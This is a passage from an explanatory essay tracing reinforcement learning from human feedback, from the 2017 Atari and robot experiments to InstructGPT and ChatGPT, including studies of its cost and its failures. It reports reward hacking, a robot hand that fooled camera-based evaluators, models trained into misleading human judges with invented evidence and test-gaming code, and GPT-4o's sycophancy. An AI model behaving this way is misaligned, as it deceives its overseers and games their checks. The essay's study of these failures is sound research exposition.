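The training slowdown would add to this, but the experiment provides no separate figure for it. Christiano had hoped that judgements would add 10 percent to the cost. The experiment missed that target because the agent was so cheap to run. His example assumed an overseer a thousand times as expensive as the agent. Relative to a small Atari network, even a person who clicked every 3.6 seconds cost 14 times more than that. At $36 a run, though, the percentage was not a practical concern.

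Researchers would have to worry about the cost of human judgements if each one took longer. The table keeps the number of judgements at 5,000 and the computing cost at $25, and changes only the judge. The expert's wage is an assumption.

| Judge | Time per judgement | Labour for 5,000 judgements | Added to the cost of computing | Judgements that $36 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor on the minimum wage | 3.6 seconds | $36 | 144% | 5,000 |
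| Contractor on the minimum wage | 1 minute | $600 | 2,400% | 300 |
| Contractor on the minimum wage | 1 hour | $36,000 | 144,000% | 5 |
| Expert at $100 an hour | 1 hour | $500,000 | 2,000,000% | 0 |

If each judgement required an hour of deliberation, an agent would have to learn from five judgements instead of 5,000 to take no more human time than the clicks did, and no result from 2017 comes near that.

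The percentages are so large partly because the computing cost so little. Half a million dollars would add only 5 percent to the cost of a $10 million training run. Careful judgement might therefore be affordable for large language models even if feedback became no more efficient, as long as the number of judgements stayed the same. But the demand for human work has also grown. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that people now probably cost more than computing for the most advanced models. They note that the later stages of training often need experts, and cite a Bloomberg report that the data-labelling company Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected to more than double that in 2025. Those sales cover many kinds of data besides comparisons, so they indicate the overall demand for human work rather than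 the price of oversight.

The researchers differed in emphasis on whether to reduce the number of human comparisons further. The preprint mentioned diminishing returns, while Leike and colleagues wrote that several hundred to several thousand comparisons were still too many for real-world problems. The preprint's remark also assumes a cheap, fast simulator, whereas a physical robot can't complete 70 hours of practice in much less than 70 hours.

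### Fewer labels for robots

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons by making better use of the agent's experience. The 2017 algorithms learned only from recent behaviour, because older experience carried rewards from an outdated reward model. *PEBBLE* kept all the experience and recalculated its rewards whenever the reward model changed. It also let the agent explore by itself before anyone judged it, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions, so the first clips showed a range of movements instead of hard-to-judge random twitching.

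PEBBLE, a 2021 paper, reported agents that matched training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks using 1,400 oracle labels. Its updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward baseline even with 2,100. In one of PEBBLE's demonstrations with human labels, the simulated Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. That is nominally an 18-fold reduction, but in both experiments the researchers judged the behaviour themselves and the evidence is a video, so the two backflips may not be equally good.

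Lee and colleagues also repeated two of the 2017 tests. Learning from clips again worked better than learning from single steps. Choosing questions that the reward models were uncertain about worked better than choosing them at random for a four-legged robot, but made no difference for simpler bodies. This suggests that careful selection helps only when there is a lot to learn.

### Fewer labels for language models

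*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to a language model with nine billion weights. The system updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and it uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. Fewer than 20,000 labels gathered this way worked as well as 200,000 collected in advance. Earlier research on choosing informative comparisons had reported gains of two to five times.

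Part of the advance was a fix for instability. Earlier systems of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. In this one, the policy's training signal for an answer is

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the answer to an alternative, and ε is a small positive constant. Without ε, a merely average answer gets a signal of zero. The researchers found that adding the constant prevented the collapse, so the model could go on learning from new labels.

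The tenfold gain is relative to a method that gathers all its labels from the untrained policy. The 2017 system already gathered labels throughout training, so the gain over its design is probably smaller. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would work as well as a billion, a thousandfold gain, but a billion is 5,000 times the number they tested. Their judge was a larger AI model trained on real human choices. It picked answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning system also assumes, so the test left out the ways human choices depart from that formula.

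Each label in this work is still a choice between two answers, and the gain comes from needing fewer labels. A comparison gives the system about one bit of information, however long the judge has thought about it. An expert who has spent an hour on a problem can also give reasons, and an agent that could learn from those reasons might need far fewer labels. This was hardly possible in 2017, because the reward models of the time could not have processed an explanation.

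### The 2026 test with scarce experts

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies almost exactly the case that Christiano's plan depends on. Ye and Benton assume that experts can judge any single output well but can judge only a small fraction of what a model produces. Ye is a researcher at Stanford and a fellow at the AI company Anthropic, where Benton works.

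A later experiment used two tasks without a checkable answer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable commercial model, read proposals for AI safety research and wrote a plan of similar length for the best first experiment. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each text and then scoring it out of 100.

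For comparison, Ye and Benton first had the expert score everything. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the expert's scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then replaced the expert with a cheaper grader built from the same model as the writer. Training on this grader's scores helped at first, but after a few hundred steps the expert's scores began to fall while the grader's kept rising. They dealt with this by periodically getting new critiques from the expert and updating the grader.

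The grader was taught in two ways. One was to turn the expert's critiques into a rubric, a marking guide that the grader read before each text. The other was fine-tuning, which trained the grader further so that it reproduced the expert's critiques and scores. The percentages below show how much of the full improvement each method achieved.

| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
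| Untaught grader | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning with less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning with more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the stories, getting from 80 to 100 percent of the improvement took roughly six times as many expert judgements. The rubrics seemed to require very little expert effort, but for the plans they did no better than an untaught grader, so the stronger model gained nothing from the advice.

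The critiques mattered more than the scores. When the researchers trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the largest fine-tuning run for stories, the writer learned to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. Graders trained on critiques without scores did as well as those trained on both. This supports Amodei's suggestion in 2017 that comments in ordinary language could save human time. How the researchers chose texts to send to the expert made no measurable difference. Random selection did as well as picking the texts on which the grader's judgments were least certain or differed most from the expert's.

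The study also needed expert judgements for evaluation, which the 2017 experiment did not. With rubrics, most of the expert's judgements went into choosing between rubrics and checking whether training had gone wrong. Each rubric drew on only ten examples, but comparing the candidate rubrics took 800 or more judgements, and each later check took another 100. Christiano and colleagues could check their agents without human judgements because the games and simulators recorded the true score. When the expert's opinion is the only standard, both training and checking require expert judgements.

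Even after these reductions, a human expert would have many judgements to make. Ye and Benton count about 3,000 judgements as a 50-fold reduction for the stories, which implies roughly 150,000 for the full-expert run. A 20-fold reduction would leave about 7,500. If each took an hour, one person would need nearly four years of full-time work, or about 25 years with the 3-fold reduction that achieved the full improvement. A large company could hire enough experts to do either. The fine-tuning method also needs a minimum amount of expert data, at least 3,000 judgements for Ye and Benton, because smaller amounts at first made the grader agree with the expert less.

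Both the writer and the grader had been trained on an enormous amount of text before the experiment, and the untaught grader's scores already tended to rise and fall with the expert's. The expert was mostly refining a standard of quality the models had already learned, whereas a 2017 reward model started with no information about what a backflip was. The result is encouraging for using experts on familiar kinds of work, but it gives less reason to expect the same savings where an expert's judgement departs from the training text.

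The main limitation is that the expert was an AI model. It came from the same company as one of the writers, fatigue didn't affect it, and its critiques followed a fixed procedure. Human experts disagree and don't fully explain their reasons, so their critiques might be harder to learn from. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

Some evidence from real people also supports this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested two reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. When rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones as well as for reaching the right verdict, both models did consistently better than versions rewarded for the verdict alone. This shows that human critiques contain something useful beyond the choice, but the tests measured the quality of the reward model, not how many expert hours a policy would need.

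### Testing whether expert judgement stretches as far

Research since 2017 has reduced the number of human judgements needed when the kind of judgement stays the same. It hasn't shown how that number changes when judgements become slower and goals harder to grasp. More careful judgements might each provide more information, so fewer would be needed. Or a complex goal, such as a good city plan, might require more judgements that each take longer.

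An experiment could measure this by giving two groups of human researchers 1,000 hours each to train a model that writes experiment plans. One group could make 10,000 judgements of six minutes each, and the other 1,000 judgements of an hour each. Half of each group would only choose between plans, and the other half would also explain their choices. This would produce four versions of the model, all trained from the same starting model. Other experts, who didn't know which version had written which plan, would then spend a day assessing each final plan, or carry out some of the experiments to see which were worth doing.

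The researchers would need to repeat this on easier and harder tasks, because a single result could reflect something peculiar to one subject. If the hour-long judgements did at least as well on all of them, that would be good evidence that feedback efficiency can improve enough to offset the cost of expertise. If they did well only with explanations, amplification would need an overseer who gives reasons the reward model can learn from, and the bare choices used in 2017 would not be enough. The worst result for Christiano's plan would be that slow judgements lose their advantage as tasks get harder, because quick judgements are least reliable on those tasks.

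## Can a cheap judge be trusted?

Two of the agents from the 2017 work learned to score well without doing what anyone wanted. A Pong agent learned to rally forever because nobody had judged play like that, so the reward model's scores for it were guesses. Preventing this calls for more judgements at the right time. A robot hand learned to look as though it was holding an object because the people judging it got it wrong, which is a problem that calls for a better judge.

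### The endless rally

The Pong failure came from a test of what online feedback contributes. Christiano and colleagues collected about 5,000 comparisons at the beginning of training, then continued training the agents without collecting more. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and returned the ball in the same sequence over and over. The synthetic oracle had made every comparison using the game's true score, so mistaken judgements can't explain the result.

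This happened because the reward model had learned from clips of an untrained Pong agent, which constantly misses the ball and rarely scores. A reward model can learn from such play that missing is bad, but it gets few examples of winning a point. Once the agent can return every ball, its play no longer resembles those clips, and the reward model rates it highly because it has learned little about scoring. Nobody compares a rally with a winning shot, so nothing corrects the agent.

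Leike and colleagues pointed out that a reward model may also overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations. Some of its estimates will be too high and others too low, but these errors don't cancel out, because training moves the agent towards whatever scores highest, and therefore towards the overestimates.

Online feedback interrupts this process. As soon as the agent starts to rally, the judge sees clips of rallies and prefers clips in which the agent wins a point. The reward model then predicts less reward for rallying, and the agent has to find something better. This works only if the judge can tell that the behaviour is bad.

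### Reward models that stop learning

The next year, Leike, Legg and Amodei joined Ibarz and other researchers in a larger test, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018). They trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, along with recordings of an expert player. They then froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

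Agents trained with a finished reward model did not score significantly better in any game than agents trained with one that was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The finished model had learned from one agent's mistakes, and a new agent could make different ones. With feedback throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops of this kind, especially when the labels contained errors, but no lasting ones.

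*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same problem in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the human judge and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the large model's scores.

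They also tried a simpler way of using a reward model, called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n the gain in true score followed

gain = d × (α − βd).

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement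 learning they found a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

Random error in the reward model can't fully explain the decline. Suppose that its score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of the apparent gain that is real is then

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise).

If the judge's errors have the same variance as the true scores, half the measured gain is real. With errors of this kind, the true score rises more slowly than the measured score but never falls. Since the true score did fall, the errors must have been of another kind, such as ones that grow as answers become more unusual.

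Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A common safeguard, penalising the policy for moving away from the original model, achieved no more than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a larger version of the same design to measure how much extra comparisons help. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers recorded the highest true score that each resulting reward model could achieve. This peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise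 it by only 40 percent.

The theory behind this treats training as a search for the best answer among those that the comparisons cover. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. This limit holds however the reward model is fitted, and it means that the distance the policy may safely move from the original model grows very slowly with the amount of data.

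But the proof assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about how good the answers are. Online feedback breaks that assumption because the policy has already learned from earlier judgements when it produces the next answers. Aouad and colleagues left this case and tests with real people for later work. Ye and Benton's experiment, which depended on fresh critiques from the expert during training, suggests that the timing of feedback matters a great deal.

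The evidence on missing feedback is fairly encouraging for Christiano and colleagues. They identified the problem in their first paper, and their remedy has held up in later experiments. It requires someone to keep judging for as long as the agent keeps learning. But in all these experiments except some of Ibarz's, the judge was right by definition.

### The hand in front of the camera

When OpenAI announced the 2017 work, it described a robot that was meant to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look like it was grasping the object. The announcement doesn't report how many labels this took or how often it happened, and the paper doesn't mention the behavior.

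The robot could have learned to deceive people without any idea that it was doing so. At some point its hand presumably passed in front of the object by chance, an evaluator preferred that clip, and training made the movement more common. Online feedback fixes the endless rally but makes this problem worse, because the evaluator promptly sees the clip and approves of it.

More labels don't help either when most evaluators make the same mistake. Suppose 70 percent of evaluators prefer the false grasp to an honest near miss. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model should score the false grasp higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Going from a hundred labels to a million would bring the estimate closer to 0.85, but the false grasp would still score higher. The 2017 experiment's allowance for random answers doesn't correct this, because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely to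 favour either clip.

Hiring more evaluators wouldn't help either if they all watched through the same camera. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that the working conditions of people who label text can bias them all in the same direction, so the usual quality check, which looks for disagreement between raters, may miss the bias.

OpenAI's solution was to add thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which the flat picture didn't show. This was a simple way to help the overseer, and it needed no AI. But someone first had to discover that the grasp was false and work out what the evaluators were missing. With a robot hand, a view from the side is enough to show the problem. It is much less obvious what to add when the task is a long argument or a complicated program.

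People can also mislead an agent by trying to help it. In the 2018 Atari experiments, contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent collected approval for repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Human feedback did clearly worse than the oracle's in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Yet rewarding signs of progress was why human feedback had worked so well in Enduro a year earlier. A judge who sees less than two seconds of play can't easily tell whether rewarding apparent progress will help or harm the agent.

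### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

A judge can miss much more in a language model's output than in a robot hand's movements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes language models' mistakes harder to spot. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the judges as well as the models.

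For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

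| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | All judgements mistaken before RLHF | All judgements mistaken after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

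In all three cases, people approved more of the answers after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. One program passed every test the judges wrote but only 27 percent of the official tests, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's attempt.

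This looks like the robot hand case again, with measurements. But a later study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems with the training. They examined the code and found that the software cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length before giving them to the policy, which by their estimate made 86 to 88 percent of the questions impossible to answer. It gave the reward models no passage at all. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't check it, the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

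Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, replaced the policy with a newer one and let it reason before answering. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original run. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, which had happened in the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the models learned so little, but it may not fully explain the reward hacking.

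Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since real judges don't have time to check long documents either. This is partly right, because most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of average length, and the judges had three. But a person in a hurry can still look up a quotation, which the reward models could not do. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, where they affected about a third of the problems, so that result may be sounder. Nobody has repeated that task with the affected problems fixed.

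The human measurements still stand. People did approve more wrong answers after this training, and they tried at least as hard to catch them. But the study no longer shows that a well-run training process has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part, so their result leaves open the more troubling possibility that a model gives fewer wrong answers overall while the remaining ones become more convincing. To test this, someone would have to show people the wrong answers from the 72 percent model.

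### Flattery in a commercial product

The clearest case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

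Among other changes, the update added a reward based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's flattery. The automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured it. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well, a decision the company later called wrong. User approval had helped to cause the problem, so asking more users whether they approved was unlikely to reveal it.

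Users' ratings cost even less than the 2017 contractors' comparisons. But the contractors followed a written guide and had no personal stake in the results, whereas ChatGPT users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. The ChatGPT episode is therefore strong evidence against relying on users' approval and weaker evidence about trained raters.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for the same tendency in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

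The researchers also showed how training magnifies such a difference. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction by the same amount, g. If the model agreed with the user a fraction p of the time before training, it afterwards agrees with probability

p × exp(βg) / (p × exp(βg) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the training. The table takes g to be 1.

| Agreement before training | After weak training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 3) |
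|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |

A model that rarely gives in to the user is fairly safe under weak training but much less so under strong training. When Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n selection on real models, flattery increased with n on questions where the reward model scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and decreased on the others. So a reward model can also make a language model more honest, and on most of these questions it gave the correction the higher score.

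Their analysis, which assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, confirms the lesson of the robot hand. If people prefer agreement, more comparisons only teach the reward model that preference more exactly. But the measurements can't show how much of the problem comes from people, because a reward model that doesn't know the right answer may also prefer a confident wrong one, even if its human raters would have chosen the correction.

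Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs. If this is right, feedback from users is the most biased kind as well as the cheapest, and paying independent raters gives some protection.

### A dead end or a useful failure?

One reading of this record is that learning from human approval was never going to lead to the oversight of very capable systems. Training selects for whatever the judge will approve, including what the judge approves by mistake. Introducing the AXRP episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Daniel Filan (2024) noted that people have long seen difficulties with the method when models are smarter than the people judging them. On this reading, fixes such as white lines and longer passages only delay the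 problem until there is another mistake that nobody can see.

The other reading is that researchers needed these failures to study the next problem, how to help the judge. Christiano assumed in his plan of March 2017 that an unaided person would not judge well enough, and Leike and colleagues wrote that year that understanding such flaws was crucial. The authors clearly expected failures and reported them openly. It is less certain that they hoped for failures, because the evidence is mainly Christiano's account from 2023.

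Unaided judges should fail on either reading, so more examples of flattery or false grasps can't show which is right. The useful evidence comes from cases in which someone improved the judge. The white lines apparently worked, and accuracy rose sharply when Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text, though they also changed the model. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on the true answers misled people far less often when it was wrong. These results favour the second reading, but in each case the researchers already knew the right answer or could easily find out what the judge was missing. OpenAI had no such advantage with GPT-4o, where the warning came from a few testers who could say only that something felt off.

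Shapira and colleagues take their findings as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI supervision. Their position seems to fit the first reading only partly, because their alternatives include debate, which still needs a human judge.

A direct test would train several language models of increasing ability on problems with known answers that raters can't check in the time allowed. For each model, one group of raters would give feedback throughout training on their own, and another would do so with the best available help, including AI critics. New raters, working under the same two conditions, would then judge only the wrong answers. If raters with help approved no more wrong answers from the strongest model than from the weakest, the failures of 2017 would look like the start of a productive line of research. If their approval of wrong answers rose as steeply as that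 of raters working alone, even from a lower starting point, help would only delay the problem, and the case for calling the method a dead end would be much stronger.

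## How the method reached commercial chatbots

Christiano tried the method on language in mid-2017, almost as soon as the paper was out. Alec Radford, who later led work on the first GPT models, helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, a type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. By Christiano's account, the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. The transformer, the design that soon replaced LSTMs, was not yet available.

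Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to begin with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate, and he was even more convinced than Christiano that both should be studied in language. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models with human feedback. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because other OpenAI researchers were still developing GPT-2, the model it would use. The team published its first results in September 2019.

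### The summariser that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles and Reddit posts. Workers hired through Scale AI read four outputs at a time and picked the best.

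The style tasks needed only 5,000 human choices. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 88 percent of the time on the cheerfulness task and 86 percent of the time on the description task. Training on 20,000 choices did not improve these results.

The team collected up to 60,000 choices for the summaries. The model mostly copied from the source text, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. By OpenAI's count, only 2.5 percent of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 97 percent in the human-written ones. A simple program that copied the first three sentences of each text scored even higher with the labellers.

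The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 19 and 8. Accuracy was therefore an advantage of copying, but it didn't explain why labellers preferred the copies to good summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four outputs about 60 percent of the time, but with the labellers only about 40 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

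A programming error caused a stranger failure when it reversed the sign of the reward one night, so the model learned to write whatever the labellers would like least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also affected another part of the training in a way that kept the prose natural. The labellers' instructions were to reject sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The system used the labellers' feedback only as data, and they had no way to raise an alarm. The researchers later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

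### Better labels, at a price

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was largely an attempt to fix the labelling. The team used Reddit posts again, with larger models built like GPT-3. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers now agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

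The team collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Longer summaries accounted for some of the gain, but after a correction for length, people still preferred this model's summaries about 65 percent of the time.

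Two faults remained after the labelling improved. The reward model gave more weight to length than people did. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. The second fault appeared when the team trained a series of policies progressively harder against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

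The labels took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000, the average comparison took nearly two minutes or more, over 20 times as long as in the 2017 experiment. This is some of the best evidence for Christiano's assumption that success with quick judgements would carry over to slower ones. However, the judgements still took far less than an hour each, and the system needed more than ten times as many comparisons as an Atari game.

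The expense also kept Stiennon and colleagues from collecting an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries, so they never tested whether the same labour would have done as much good if spent on writing demonstrations. The later dispute over whether RLHF sped up AI depended partly on that missing comparison.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

According to Christiano, the 2020 result seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which split off into a separate team. Others stayed with Christiano to work on tasks where people needed AI help.

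Lowe's group described its work in the InstructGPT paper of March 2022, in which the task was now almost anything a customer might type. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, most of them sent in by customers or written by the contractors. They then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. For the reinforcement learning, the group used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The group found that in 85 percent of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3. This fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 was given some examples to follow. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

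The model also treated false premises as true and hedged on simple questions. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many factors to be sure. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

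OpenAI put InstructGPT into use before publishing the paper on it. The company had offered customers an early version, trained only on demonstrations, since January 2021, and made InstructGPT the default a year later. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. According to a footnote in its announcement, the deployed models used the same feedback data but a "slightly different training method" from the paper's.

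OpenAI's later index of its models lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as fine-tuned on human-written answers and on outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls their successor, text-davinci-003, a true RLHF model. Models trained with human ratings therefore seem to have reached most customers well before models trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. This supports Christiano's view that supervised training could have produced a fairly good commercial chatbot, though it doesn't show how good.

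ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it used the InstructGPT methods with small changes in how it gathered the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. They also talked with the chatbot, and the researchers picked one of its messages at random, generated alternatives and had trainers rank them. The company repeated this process several times but did not say how many conversations or rankings it used.

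OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that ChatGPT was wordy, partly because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. The 2020 reward model had similarly favoured long summaries. ChatGPT also wrote plausible nonsense, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to correct this.

### What changed between Atari and InstructGPT

In 2022 the core of the 2017 method was intact, though most of what surrounded it had changed. People still compared outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and a policy trained on the reward model's scores. The policy now learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of the algorithm that trained the 2017 robots.

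#### A model that could already write

Unlike the 2017 agents, which began by moving at random, InstructGPT started from GPT-3, which had already learned from an enormous amount of text. The demonstrations then taught it the general form of a helpful answer, so the human rankings only had to refine its answers. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second). For the largest model, the demonstration stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together added 1.8 percent to the computing used for GPT-3.

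The starting point also affected how far human judgement carried over to new tasks. A 2017 reward model trained on Pong learned nothing about Breakout. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or explain a piece of code, even though more than 96 percent of its training prompts were in English. This matters a great deal for cheap oversight because, as Ouyang and colleagues pointed out, it is too expensive to have people supervise a model on every task. However, they showed the carry-over only with hand-picked prompts and didn't measure how often it worked.

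#### One reward for a whole answer

The 2017 reward model scored every step of a clip, on the assumption that people judged the clip by the sum of those scores. Reward models for language give a complete answer one score, and the complete answer is also what people judge, so the dispute over whether people really add up rewards within a clip mostly disappears. The learning algorithm still has to determine which words contributed to the score.

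The same problem arises in conversation, over a longer span. ChatGPT's trainers ranked alternative versions of a single message without seeing how the conversation would have continued after each. A reply that makes someone happy now but misleads them later is much like a clip of a speeding car that ends before the car hits a wall.

#### A penalty for drifting

Ziegler and colleagues took another addition from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. The policy maximises

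R = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r(x, y) the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has not changed the probability of an answer, the logarithm is zero and the model keeps the full score. The more likely training has made the answer, the more the model pays for it.

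Suppose that the reward model scores a sensible summary 2.0 and an odd one 2.5, overrating the odd one because it was not trained on anything like it. Suppose also that training has made the sensible summary 20 times as likely as before, and the odd one a million times as likely. The table uses two values of β from the 2019 paper, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

| | Sensible summary | Odd summary |
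|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Logarithm of the change in probability | 3.0 | 13.8 |
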